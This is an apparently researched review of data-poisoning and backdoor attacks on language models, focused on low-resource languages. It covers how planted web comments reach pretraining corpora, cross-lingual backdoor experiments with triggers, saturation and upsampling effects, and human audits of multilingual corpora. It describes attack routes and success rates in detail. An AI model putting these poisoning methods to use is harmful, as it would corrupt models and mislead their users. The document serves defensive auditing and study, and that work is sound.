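Many teams working on small languages continue pretraining a finished model on their own text instead of pretraining one from scratch. *Layer of Truth* found that very little poisoned text at this stage could flip a model's factual beliefs. *Winter Soldier*, by Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, showed that pretraining can teach a model behaviour that appears nowhere in its training text.

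### From a web page to the corpus

All these experiments put the poison straight into the training data. An outsider's text has to get through the crawl and the curation pipeline first, and in July 2026 Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often it would. They looked at comments that outsiders leave on other people's websites, and they split the chance of inclusion into three parts:

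P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

Each probability applies only to pages that passed the step before. To estimate the first, the researchers looked for comment systems on 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl archive and found them on 3.4%. They replaced existing comments in saved copies of the pages with their own text, posting nothing on real sites. They ran the copies through the published tools for Dolma 3, the corpus used to train the open model Olmo 3. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments.

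The last probability, 5.5%, is the product of three filters. The table shows what would happen to a million crawled pages at these rates.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment system | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Simple rules on web address, length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| English filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
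| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

A deduplication step made no difference. The filters remove about 19 of every 20 pages that reach them, but only 7.2% of pages with their original comments got through, so most of the loss has nothing to do with the planted text. The filters evaluate each page as a whole, and a comment of 37 words, the average in this test, seldom changes the result for a long page. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise comments over several rounds in response to the filters' decisions, but the share that got through did not rise significantly.

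They point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067% of documents. But an attacker could poison that much of Common Crawl only by commenting on every page that allows comments.

The estimate may overstate the danger for two reasons. The 3.4% includes every page with a comment system, but in the researchers' count of platforms, only about 23% of such pages let people comment without an account. Counting only those would reduce the 0.13% to about 0.03%. Spam protection that doesn't show in a saved page would reduce it further.

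The other problem is that the threshold of 250 documents from the earlier experiments may not apply to comments. Graf and colleagues combine that threshold with the estimate to conclude that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages. But Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, mostly gibberish, while 250 comments of average length contain about 9,400 words. Nobody has shown that so little text, surrounded by ordinary pages, would create a backdoor.

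The estimate also comes from one pipeline and one public crawl. AI companies run their own crawlers and filters, which may let through more or less poison.

### Adverts and rewritten text

Advertisers also pay to put text on other people's pages, often without the site owner seeing it first. Graf and colleagues found that this text doesn't reach a corpus. Common Crawl saves a page's code as the server sends it, before any scripts run. The advert space is normally empty at that point, because an automatic auction fills it only when someone opens the page in a browser. Of more than a million advert slots on 330,567 saved pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders, a few held image banners, and none held a text advert.

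Some crawlers do run a page's scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 pages that way. About three-quarters of the advert slots then showed an advert inside a frame from another website, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained readable text, all of it either topic links generated by Google or stray code. The study left out sponsored articles and other adverts that publishers place themselves. These are part of the page's text, so an auditor still has to look for them.

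Some developers also have a language model rewrite messy web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on the four kinds of poison that Zhang and colleagues had used, asking GPT-4o-mini to rephrase poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia. The random characters of the gibberish attack survived in 1.2% of pages, and word-for-word repetition of a question survived in 1.0%. In pages meant to make a model answer harmful requests, the trigger survived 6.7% of the time, but the harmful content survived 70%. Claims that one company's product was better than another's survived in 65.3% of pages.

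Rewriting therefore protects well against strange strings but poorly against false claims. It may make false claims harder to spot, because they end up in the same clean prose as the text around them. It is also less useful in low-resource languages, where few models write well enough to rewrite text without adding errors.

### What planted claims did to the models

After showing that comments can get into a corpus, Graf and colleagues tested how such comments affect models. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They checked how often each model gave a higher probability to a new sentence favouring the attacker's choice than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Clean models did so a little over half the time.

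The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to that figure, first in base models, which have had only pretraining, and then after clean fine-tuning. The columns differ in how much of the pretraining text was poisoned.

| Parameters | Base, 0.001% poisoned | Base, 0.1% poisoned | Fine-tuned, 0.001% poisoned | Fine-tuned, 0.1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
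| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

The base models shifted by about 20 points at the higher rate regardless of size, but larger models shifted more at the lower rate. This fits the finding that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. The larger models were trained on more text, so the same 0.001% came to about 26,000 poisoned tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest.

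Fine-tuning removed most of the effect in the larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of its shift at the higher rate, and the two largest kept less than 15%. The two or three points that remained are hard to distinguish from chance because there were only 20 test questions for each pair of rivals. Poison written as plain text, without labels for questions and answers, worked equally well on the base models, but its effect on the 1.3-billion-parameter model vanished after fine-tuning.

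This result is more reassuring than the earlier one from Zhang and colleagues, whose slanted comparisons survived fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two groups used different fine-tuning data, and neither tested whether that explains the difference. The reassurance applies only to fine-tuned models, so a base model that a team publishes or uses to score text still has the full shift.

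### Filters outside English

The filters in this study were built for an English corpus. The language filter kept only pages that contained two common English words and that a classifier rated at least 65% likely to be English. The quality classifier ran afterward, so it scored only pages that had passed as English. Even simple rules depend on language. For example, a limit on average word length that suits English would wrongly reject much good text in German, which has longer words, or in Chinese, which has shorter ones.

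About 60% of the pages failed the English filter, and many of them were presumably in other languages. A multilingual developer keeps such pages. Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb2 from the documents that an English filter with the same 65% cut-off had rejected, which were also about 60% of the total.

The pipeline replaces the single cut-off with one for each language. Each cut-off is the median of the language identification tool's confidence scores for documents given that language's label, minus one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores spread). It is limited to between 0.3 and 0.9. Arabic and Russian did best with cut-offs above 0.8. Swahili did best at about 0.3, and even that removed almost 65% of the documents labelled Swahili.

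Penedo and colleagues built the list of common words by counting words in reference text, mainly each language's Wikipedia. In some languages that text contained so much English that English words got onto the list. The researchers also used Wikipedia to set the limits for most quality rules, or the language identification tool's training text for languages without a Wikipedia. They set the repetition limits from the crawled pages themselves, so a language whose crawled pages are mostly repetitive will have a looser limit.

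For the languages that needed the extra filter of distinctive words, the pipeline still kept a document without any of those words if its web address contained the language's name or code, or a related domain ending. Without this exception, the filter would have removed too much real text in some languages, such as English-based pidgins. Documents kept this way are worth checking separately in an audit.

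Nobody has repeated the inclusion estimate for such a pipeline. For a rough comparison, assume that pages in a small language accept comments and pass the simple rules as often as the pages in Graf and colleagues' sample. With correct language labels and no quality classifier, about 0.7% of pages would then carry a comment into the corpus, five times the English figure. The true number could be well above or below this, since comment sections may be rarer on such sites and FineWeb2's rules are different. Graf and colleagues also expect planted text to reach a larger share of a small language's pages.

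### Three proposed fixes

Graf and colleagues suggest three changes to curation pipelines but tested none of them. They also suggest that site owners require accounts, moderate comments and limit how fast people can post.

Comment-aware extraction software would separate comments from the main text of a page and either drop them or filter them more strictly. This would address the main weakness of current filters, which can let a bad comment into the corpus because the article it is attached to is good. Dropping all comments would probably do little harm to an English corpus. In a small language, comments may be some of the only informal writing online, so it would be better to filter them separately or have a person review just the comments.

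Provenance-aware filtering would flag pages where anyone can post without an account, or give them less weight in training. The filter can recognise the comment system from the page's code, so nobody has to read the page's language. But it would also penalise unpoisoned pages, and many community websites run on free software with open comments.

The third proposal is to compare successive crawls of the same page and flag pages with new comments. New comments on a news story from last week are normal, but a burst of comments on hundreds of pages that had received none for years is suspicious in any language. The comparison has to happen before deduplication, which may treat two versions of a page that differ by one comment as near-identical and keep only one. For data that others have already processed, this means going back to the original crawls. FineWeb2's developers have also released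 a version from before the quality filters, but the pipeline had already removed duplicates from it.

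## Experiments on poison that crosses from one language to another

A multilingual model uses the same parameters for all its languages, so something it learns in English can help it in Swahili. A backdoor might spread in the same way. An attacker could then plant poison in a language that nobody at the developer reads and use it against people who write in English or Chinese, and an audit of the English and Chinese data would miss it.

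Several groups have tried to make poison cross from one language to another, with success rates from zero to nearly 100%. The rates differ partly because the groups counted different things as crossing.

### Translation between six languages

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation*, trained a model to translate between English, Indonesian, Malay, Javanese, Tagalog and Tamil. The training data had 98.78 million pairs of translated sentences, with 54.08 million in Indonesian–English and only 430,000 in Malay–Javanese. The researchers put 1,024 poisoned pairs into the Malay–Javanese data and tested whether the model then mistranslated certain Indonesian words into English. The poisoned pairs made up 0.24% of the Malay–Javanese data and about 0.001% of all the training data.

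The best attack succeeded on 19.9% of the Indonesian–English tests, although the researchers had not altered the Indonesian–English data. They had added Indonesian sentences with false English translations to the Malay–Javanese data, so the poison was mislabeled more than it was in another language. Mislabeled text is common in web-mined collections, which makes the attack realistic, but language identification tools have some chance of catching it. Discarding the 20% of sentence pairs that matched their language labels worst removed about half of this poison.

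Two other methods altered pairs that really were in Malay and Javanese, and each succeeded on about 13% of the Indonesian–English tests. The same filter removed 24% of the poison from one method, only slightly more than the share of clean data it removed, and almost none from the other. The altered sentences still contained the Indonesian word and its false English translation, so the model could learn the link directly.

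A test with Tamil, which has its own script, showed how much a backdoor's spread between languages depends on spelling. After the researchers poisoned the Tamil–Javanese data, the backdoor worked about 90% of the time in that pair and about 62% of the time from Tamil into English or Indonesian. It never worked from English into Indonesian, because the English text contained no Tamil words to trigger it.

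The attacks did little visible damage to the model. Native speakers who rated 50 translations in each of two directions gave the poisoned model nearly the same marks as a clean one. But the misfiled sentences lowered the Malay–Javanese score from 16.0 to 11.2 on BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a translation matches a reference. The average over all directions stayed at 20.6, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the drop.

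### Fine-tuning data in twelve languages

He, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test on chat models in *TUBA*. Their trigger was a sentence added to the user's request and translated into each language they tested. A backdoor learned in Spanish therefore had to activate on a French sentence that had never served as a trigger in training. The planted behaviour was to write a hateful sentence, refuse to answer or name a company.

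The fine-tuning data had 5,000 examples in each of twelve languages: English, German, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Russian, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese. The researchers poisoned 20% of the examples in one or two of these languages. Most of their tests used the 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, an open multilingual model.

Poisoning one language made the hateful sentence appear in over 99% of tests in that language, but the effect spread unevenly to others. Poisoning Spanish and Indonesian together worked better. The results for the other ten languages fell into two groups, those in BLOOM's pretraining data (English, French, Portuguese, Vietnamese and Chinese) and those not in it (German, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Thai). The table gives the average success rate in each group.

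| Planted behaviour | Five languages in BLOOM's pretraining | Five languages not in it |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful sentence | 96% | 11% |
| Refusal in English | 100% | 40% |
| Refusal in the user's language | 85% | 13% |
| Company name | 99% | 1% |

The model and the poison were the same for both groups, so this is good evidence that a backdoor spreads to a language more easily if the model was pretrained on it. One result fits this less well: poisoning only the Russian or only the Japanese data spread the hateful sentence to some other languages more than half the time, although BLOOM had not been pretrained on either language.

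He and colleagues also fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, to refuse requests. The Thai results are the most relevant to neglected languages. Poisoned Thai data produced refusals in 3.7% of tests in other languages with GPT-3.5-turbo and 95.0% with GPT-4o. He and colleagues suspect that the older model had too little training in Thai. If they are right, the risk of poison spreading from small languages grows as models get better at those languages.

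These tests favoured the attacker, however, because the fine-tuning data for the OpenAI models was all in the poisoned language, with no clean examples in other languages that might have confined the behaviour to one. The study also reports an average success rate of 99% across 26 languages, but in that test the request stayed in the poisoned language, French or Chinese, and only the answer had to be in another. The rate for answers in Yoruba was 89% or 96%, depending on which language was poisoned, but this doesn't show that a request written in Yoruba would trigger the backdoor.

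Smaller amounts of poison also crossed between languages. With 250 poisoned examples in each of two languages (0.8% of the data), the attack's average success rate on BLOOM for refusals in English was above 65%. Later training on 6,000 clean examples, 500 in each language, lowered the average for the original amount of poison only from 74.7% to 71.4%.

### No transfer in three smaller models

Li, Liu and colleagues (May 2026) reported a simplified version of this experiment in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*. They used two Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and a Qwen model with 4 billion. To make the model mention a company, they poisoned English or Chinese examples in two ways, then tested each model in the two languages they had left clean. The success rate was 0% in all 24 combinations.

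The two experiments differed in several ways at once.

| | BLOOM experiments | Llama and Qwen experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 560 million to 7.1 billion | 1 to 4 billion |
| Languages in the fine-tuning data | 12 | 3 (English, Chinese, French) |
| Examples per language | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Poisoned examples | 1,000 in each of one or two languages | 200 in one language |
| Poisoned share of all the data | 1.7% or 3.3% | 3.3% |
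| Planted behaviour | Hateful sentence, refusal or company name | Company name |

The number of poisoned examples might explain the zeros. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor needs a nearly constant number of documents, as described in the previous section, and 200 may have been too few for this one. The poisoned share of the data cannot explain the zeros, since it was at least as high in the smaller models.

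In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, poisoned English data made the company's name appear in only about 1% of English answers. Even if the backdoor had transferred fully to French, Li and colleagues' 300 French tests would have produced about three cases on average, and none about one time in twenty. Their finding of no cases is therefore weak evidence about transfer in that model. The backdoor worked much more often within Chinese, so the tests with poisoned Chinese data are better evidence.

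Li and colleagues also describe no trigger in their set-up. If there was none, the model had no cue for when to mention the company, so low rates are unsurprising even in the poisoned language. The choice of behaviour matters too. In BLOOM, a company name planted in a single language also spread poorly outside English and Spanish, and the rates above 90% came from poisoning two languages.

Li and colleagues suggest that their models were too weak in several languages for a backdoor to pass between those languages. The split between BLOOM's two groups of languages broadly supports this idea. Size alone is a weaker explanation, because some of the effect reached other languages even in the smallest BLOOM model, which has 560 million parameters, about half as many as the smallest Llama. He and colleagues report that the largest BLOOM model averaged 57% success for refusals in the user's language,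 almost twice the smallest model's average. The smallest must therefore have averaged at least 28%, and the two poisoned languages can account for no more than 17 points of that.

Other evidence suggests that a Qwen model of this size can transfer what it learns between languages. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve models' reasoning in one language at a time. For Qwen3-4B, training in Bengali improved reasoning in Chinese more than training in any other non-Chinese language did. These results concern reasoning rather than backdoors, and transfer into Swahili and Telugu was weaker, but it seems unlikely that this model is generally unable to carry learning across languages.

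The null result shows at most that transfer isn't automatic. A better test would first make a backdoor work reliably in one language on these small models, then test it in other languages.

### Three models of similar size

Beniwal, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!*, compared three models of similar size, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each to judge the toxicity of sentences in English, German, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi. In one language at a time, they gave wrong labels to sentences containing a trigger word. They used the same word in every language, which should make transfer easier than in the tests with translated triggers.

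The table shows the results for one trigger, with 1,000 poisoned sentences among 24,000, averaged over the choice of poisoned language.

| Model | Success in the poisoned language | Average in the other five | Highest in any other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse, 8 billion | 76% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 92% | 15% | 92.8% |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 99% | 15% | 78.0% |

The backdoor usually worked in the language where the researchers planted it, so these low transfer rates are more informative than the zeros from the smaller models. Aya showed almost no transfer, although its developers built it specifically for multilingual use. Neither a model's size nor its skill in many languages is enough to make a backdoor transfer. Beniwal and colleagues' figures contradict their description of the attack as equally effective within and between languages.

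The high rates were also unstable. With another trigger, 600 poisoned English sentences made Gemma fail in 92% to 100% of tests in each of the other languages, but with 1,000 sentences the failure rate was at most 2.4% in any of them. Adding poison should not weaken the attack, so something else probably changed between runs. The researchers tried learning rates that differed tenfold, along with other training settings, which may explain the difference.

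Hindi was the only language in the study with a non-Latin script. In the tests summarized in the table, poisoned Hindi data never raised the success rate in another language above 1.8%. With a different trigger, the rate reached 27% in German on the Llama model. An auditor can't safely ignore Hindi on this evidence, but poison from Hindi crossed into other languages much less readily than poison from Portuguese.

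The attack lowered the Llama model's accuracy on ordinary sentences by 10 to 21 percentage points in whichever language the researchers had poisoned, and changed it little in most others. An average over six languages would hide much of that drop, as it did in the translation experiment. Separate scores for each language would show it, provided that a test exists for the poisoned language.

### When a few texts make up much of a language

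Small languages could be easier to poison because a modest number of texts makes up a large share of the available data, an effect called saturation. The 1,024 poisoned pairs in the translation experiment were 0.24% of the Malay–Javanese data but would have been 0.002% of the Indonesian–English data. The imbalance can be far greater on the web. Many FineWeb2 languages have no more than 100 documents, so 100 planted pages would make up at least half the documents in any of them if they passed the filters.

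Writing those pages once required someone who knew the language. In *Low-Resource Languages LLM Disinformation is Within Reach*, Kucharavy (2025) concluded from work on Walliserdeutsch, a Swiss German dialect, that language models can now help produce disinformation even in low-resource languages. That makes saturation easier, but it doesn't show how the pages would affect a model trained on them.

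Very heavy poisoning in one language clearly damages a model's performance in that language. In *Evaluating Language Model Vulnerability to Poisoning Attacks in Low-Resource Settings*, Plant, Giuffrida and colleagues (2024) altered the examples used to train language models for particular tasks. When they poisoned over half the examples, performance fell by more than 30% on average for BERT, which is older and much smaller than today's chat models. They found that models for Basque were vulnerable to the same kind of attack. Poisoning half of a small Basque dataset might mean altering only a few hundred examples, whereas poisoning half of the English web is infeasible.

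Whether saturation matters at lower rates probably depends on the kind of poison. A backdoor with a rare trigger has no clean text to compete with, and its success depends mainly on the number of poisoned documents, so poisoning a larger share of a small language's text would give the attacker little advantage. But a planted claim competes with pages that give the correct version, and a small language may have only a handful of those.

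The translation experiment offers some indirect support. Wang and colleagues compared Indonesian words that also exist in Malay with words that don't. In a larger test with 4,096 poisoned pairs, the attack on Indonesian–English translation succeeded 19% of the time for shared nouns and 32% for other nouns. The rates for adjectives were 11% and 19%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared words were harder to attack because the training data contained more clean examples of them. That explanation concerns the amount of clean data for individual words rather than for a whole language. None of these experiments planted the same claim in a high-resource language and a low-resource one and compared the effects.

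Saturation mainly endangers people who use the small language. To reach other people, the planted claim has to transfer to their language, and for most subjects the model has also trained on plenty of English text that contradicts it. The exception may be a subject covered only in the small language, such as a village or a local politician. An English speaker who asks about it could get an answer based entirely on planted pages.

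### When training repeats the poison

Upsampling a small language also repeats any poison in it. Developers of translation models often upsample with a method called temperature sampling. They draw from each language pair with a probability proportional to

n^(1/T)

where n is the number of sentence pairs it has and T is a setting called the temperature. At T = 1, every sentence pair in the corpus has the same chance. A higher temperature gives the small languages more weight, and at very high temperatures all languages get equal shares whatever their size.

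Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 1.5 in their main experiments. A single Malay–Javanese pair therefore came up more often than a single Indonesian–English pair by a factor of

(54.08 million / 0.43 million)^(1 − 1/1.5) ≈ 126^(1/3) ≈ 5

The 1,024 poisoned pairs appeared in training as often as about 5,100 pairs would have in the Indonesian–English data, a factor of about five. If every language pair had made up an equal share of training, the factor would have been 126.

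In a direct comparison of sampling methods, equal shares gave the highest attack success in Malay–Javanese and Malay–English but the lowest in Indonesian–English, the attack's target. Changing the sampling temperature also mattered mostly within the poisoned pair. In this one translation model, upsampling increased the danger to users of the poisoned language but not to others.

Upsampling factors in language model training are often smaller. At the 2.5-fold upsampling used for TildeOpen, an open model for European languages, 100 poisoned documents would appear 250 times in total. That may be less effective than 250 different documents, since a model that sees a trigger in the same few contexts could memorise those documents without learning a general rule.

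Upsampling also repeats the clean text in the same language, so the ratio of false to true pages about a claim stays the same. It helps a triggered backdoor more than a false claim. Deduplication doesn't prevent this repetition, because developers upsample after removing duplicates. If an attacker posts ten copies of a page, deduplication may remove nine, but upsampling may then add several back. An auditor who can't read a language can still ask for its repetition factor and check the most heavily repeated sources first.

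## Audits by people who read samples

Much of what researchers know about the quality of corpora in low-resource languages comes from people who read random samples and labelled each piece of text. These readers were looking for noise rather than poison. But a team with few tools would probably check its data the same way, and these audits give some idea of how reliable this method is.

### One hundred lines per language

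Kreutzer and colleagues audited 205 corpora from five web-mined datasets, where each corpus is one dataset's text in one language. OSCAR and mC4 contain ordinary text, while CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix contain sentences paired with translations. The readers were 51 volunteers from the language technology community who together knew roughly 70 languages well. The researchers focused on the smallest languages in each dataset and on languages for which they had found a proficient speaker.

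They drew 100 random lines from each corpus, or took every line if there were fewer. A line could be anything from a single word to a short paragraph. One volunteer read each line and gave it one of six labels:

- Natural sentence: about five words or more in the right language, with an adequate translation if the line was a pair.
- Short phrase: a correct single word or a few words.
- Boilerplate: formulaic or automatically generated text, such as "Reference number: 13634".
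- Wrong translation: a pair in the right two languages whose halves differ in meaning.
- Wrong language.
- Not language: codes, garbled characters or a bare name.

The first three labels counted as correct. The researchers asked volunteers to be lenient about small mistakes because they wanted an upper limit on quality.

| Dataset | Corpora audited | Correct lines, all languages counted equally | Correct lines, weighted by language size | Corpora under 50% correct |
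|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 29% | 54% | 44 |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 76% | 83% | 4 |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 24% | 51% | 19 |
| OSCAR | 51 | 87% | 99% | 11 |
| mC4 | 48 | 72% | 93% | 9 |

In total, 87 corpora were less than half correct, including the 15 with no correct lines. The difference between the two averages helps explain why few people had noticed. A random line from mC4 has a 63% chance of being in one of its eight largest languages, and the text in all eight is nearly perfect.

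Some corpora were largely in a different language from the one on the label. In mC4, much of the text labelled as Shona, a language of Zimbabwe, was Kinyarwanda from Rwanda, and much of the text labelled as Hawaiian was Twi from Ghana. Kreutzer and colleagues also checked the language codes in a sixth dataset, JW300, made from a religious website. It had 48 corpora labelled as sign languages that were in unrelated written languages such as English or Spanish, probably because the crawled pages had sign-language videos embedded in them. Across all six datasets, they found 83 wrong or nonstandard codes.

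### Readers who don't speak the language

Where no speaker was available, volunteers used dictionaries and web searches. Searching for a whole sentence often leads to the page it came from, whose address or headlines may name the language. Even someone who doesn't know the language can see that a translation is probably wrong if the two halves of the pair contain different numbers. A native speaker could label 100 well-formed English lines in under two minutes, but labeling 100 lines with dictionaries and searches took up to two hours.

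Kreutzer and colleagues tested how well non-speakers could label samples by having them relabel lines that proficient speakers had already labelled. For ten languages in CCAligned, the two groups agreed on whether a line was correct 79% of the time. With all six labels, the reported average agreement was 66%, although the figures listed for the ten languages average 54%. For six languages in OSCAR, which has no translations to judge, agreement was 98%.

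High agreement is easy to reach when nearly everything in a corpus is bad. In Bambara, the speaker had rejected 94% of the lines, so someone who rejected every line without reading it would have agreed 94% of the time. The non-speaker agreed 96% of the time. In Javanese, the non-speaker agreed 92% of the time, slightly less than the 95% from rejecting everything. Turkish and Italian had more good text, and the non-speakers agreed 64% and 69% of the time, compared with 55% and 64% for rejecting everything.

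Non-speakers can therefore tell that a corpus is badly broken, which is the main thing Kreutzer and colleagues wanted to establish. They are much less reliable at sorting individual lines in a partly good corpus, which an auditor looking for poison needs to do. The sample is also small for this purpose. By the formula given earlier, finding no poison in 100 lines only makes it likely that less than 3% of the corpus's lines are poisoned.

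### Two audits of very many languages

*Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (Bapna, Caswell and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google collected web text in 1,503 small languages and audited 72 of them with a similar method. Google added labels for text in the wrong dialect or in a dialect the reader couldn't identify. It scored each language, giving full credit for correct text, half credit for boilerplate and less for dialect problems. The median score was 80%. Even after several rounds of filtering, an average of 16% of the text was in the wrong language and 10% was boilerplate.

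Close relatives of major languages had the worst text, especially varieties of Arabic. Bapna and colleagues were suspicious of perfect scores. Northeastern Dinka, Zarma and Dombe all scored 100, which may mean the crawl found only a narrow range of text, usually religious. Such a homogeneous corpus looks clean to a reader but depends on very few sources.

Before the audit, the researchers had used word counts to choose which languages to examine more closely. They compared the 40 most common words in each crawled corpus with the common words in text they already had for that language, and read samples from the 179 languages where the two differed most. Of more than a billion supposedly Moroccan Arabic sentences, 95% mentioned casinos, gambling or similar subjects. The 570 million sentences in Scottish Gaelic came mostly from one site, and the most common word was the Gaelic for "download".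 The researchers wrote filters for 62 of the 179 languages. Counting words requires no knowledge of the language, so it is a good way to choose which corpora the few available readers should check, but a few hundred poisoned documents would rarely change a corpus's 40 most common words.

Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze (2024), in *GlotCC*, checked 653 randomly chosen languages in their own corpus, reading up to 20 pages in each. They couldn't find speakers for so many languages, so they relied on clues in the pages: a language code in the URL or HTML, a country's flag, a contact address, or the name of the language in the text. On average, 93% of the text labeled as a given language was in that language, and the median was 100%.

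These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers left out languages they couldn't identify. The small sample is less of a problem than it seems, because at least half of the 1,275 languages in the corpus have no more than 14 documents, so 20 pages would often have covered everything.

These clues are good evidence against accidental mislabelling, since the owner of a Kinyarwanda site has no reason to label it as Shona. They are less useful against poisoning, because whoever makes a web page controls all of them. Someone who plants a page in a small language can give it the correct language code and a local address, and a reader who relies on the clues would approve it without understanding the text.

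### Whether quality has improved

The results of more recent audits vary widely by language. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) reports an audit in which the dataset's developers read 200 documents in each of 22 languages they spoke. For most languages, at most about 3% of the documents were in the wrong language. The figure was 31% for Asturian, 11% for Scottish Gaelic and 7% for Norwegian Nynorsk, which all have more widely used relatives or neighbours. The readers also judged about 10% of documents to be unnatural, and up to 30% in some languages.

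Lombard has about 3.5 million speakers in Italy and Switzerland, and its corpora are in much worse condition. For *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (Signoroni and Rychlý, 2026), a native speaker labeled 100 examples from each available corpus, using the labels from Kreutzer and colleagues. The table shows four large web-based corpora and OLDI Seed, a small collection that people translated and checked.

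| Corpus | Examples in the corpus | Natural sentences and short phrases | Boilerplate | Wrong translation, wrong language or not language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB (Lombard–English) | 8.7 million | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| HPLT 3.0 | 1.6 million | 12% | 1% | 87% |
| Glot500 | 342,000 | 45% | 23% | 32% |
| CulturaX | 4,800 | 7% | 93% | 0% |
| OLDI Seed (Lombard–Italian) | 6,200 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Nearly all the boilerplate in CulturaX came from bot-made Wikipedia articles about towns and railway stations. Kreutzer and colleagues counted boilerplate as correct, so by their measure this corpus would have scored 100%.

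WikiMatrix is a rare case in which two audits covered the same dataset and language. Kreutzer and colleagues found 13% of its Lombard–English pairs correct, and Signoroni and Rychlý later found 25% usable, without counting boilerplate. The copy in the later audit had about a quarter as many pairs, probably because someone had filtered it more strictly, so the higher figure doesn't show that the dataset itself improved.

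*Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026) describes an October 2026 audit in which a native speaker labelled documents from the Slovak part of FineWeb2 without seeing where they came from. Two of 25 randomly chosen documents were junk or in the wrong language, but with so small a sample, the true rate could be as high as 25%.

Šuppa and colleagues used a language model to search the Slovak corpus and found a network of machine-generated pages on two free hosting services. The network contained 1.4 million documents, 5.3% of the corpus, and had passed all of FineWeb2's filters. The native speaker read 19 of its pages, rejected 14 and passed the other five as acceptable Slovak. The model had also labelled a second group of sites as machine-translated, but the speaker rejected only one of 14 pages from it. Either the model mislabelled those sites or the translation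 was good enough to pass.

These audits suggest that wrong-language text is now uncommon in corpora for languages with a moderate amount of web text, but still very common for some of the smallest languages. They don't establish a firm trend, because none of the later audits checked the languages Kreutzer and colleagues had sampled again in newer corpora. Machine-written text is a growing problem for auditors. The Slovak network was almost absent before 2022 and made up 39% of one crawl's Slovak documents in 2023.

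### Wikipedias that few speakers write

An American teenager who didn't speak Scots wrote more than 20,000 articles for the Scots Wikipedia, largely in English with altered spellings and words looked up in a dictionary. The articles stood for years until a Reddit user drew attention to them in August 2020, and volunteers then deleted or rewrote many of them. The teenager seems to have meant well, but an attacker could have used the same opportunity.

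The Greenlandic Wikipedia had one administrator with academic knowledge of the language, who spent much effort deleting machine-made nonsense. Only one or two Greenlandic speakers had contributed in twenty years. In September 2025, Wikimedia's language committee decided to close the edition and move any remaining content to a site for projects in development. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* lists the risk that the articles would misrepresent the language among the reasons. Closing an edition stops new damage but doesn't remove the old articles from corpora developers have already built.

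In both cases, someone who knew the language had to notice the problem, and most small editions have few such people. Gujarati Wikipedia had about 30,800 articles, 84 active editors and three administrators in May 2026, according to *Small wikis in the age of AI* (2026), a post on the Wikimedia movement's blog, Diff. By comparison, 316 people voted when German Wikipedia decided in February 2026 to ban most AI-generated text, nearly four times the number of active editors on Gujarati Wikipedia. The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* reports that even there, opponents argued that nobody could enforce the ban without a reliable way to detect such text.

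Auditors can use Wikipedia's edit histories to find suspect articles without reading them. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) checked 889 articles in many languages. It flagged an article if its history showed that someone had made it with Wikipedia's translation tool, if the creator's username ended in "bot", or if most of its recent editors were such accounts. It flagged 13.3% of articles overall and 41.5% of those in Swahili. *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation* (2024) similarly uses metadata to train classifiers that recognise template-translated articles in the Egyptian Arabic edition.

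A flag of this kind shows only how someone made an article, which may still be good. Diff reports that across Indian-language Wikipedias, editors delete articles made with the translation tool less often than articles written from scratch. The check also misses anyone who pastes in machine translation from an account with an ordinary name. It works best for choosing which articles a speaker should read first.

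Checking a translation also requires the original text. The Open Knowledge Association, which pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with AI, tracked the corrections to 119 articles in ten language pairs. Its founder writes in Diff's *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026) that translators changed 27% of the AI's text before publication, and that 5% to 6% of the errors had altered the meaning. A reader who sees only the finished article can notice clumsy wording, but may be unable to tell that a fluent sentence contradicts the original.

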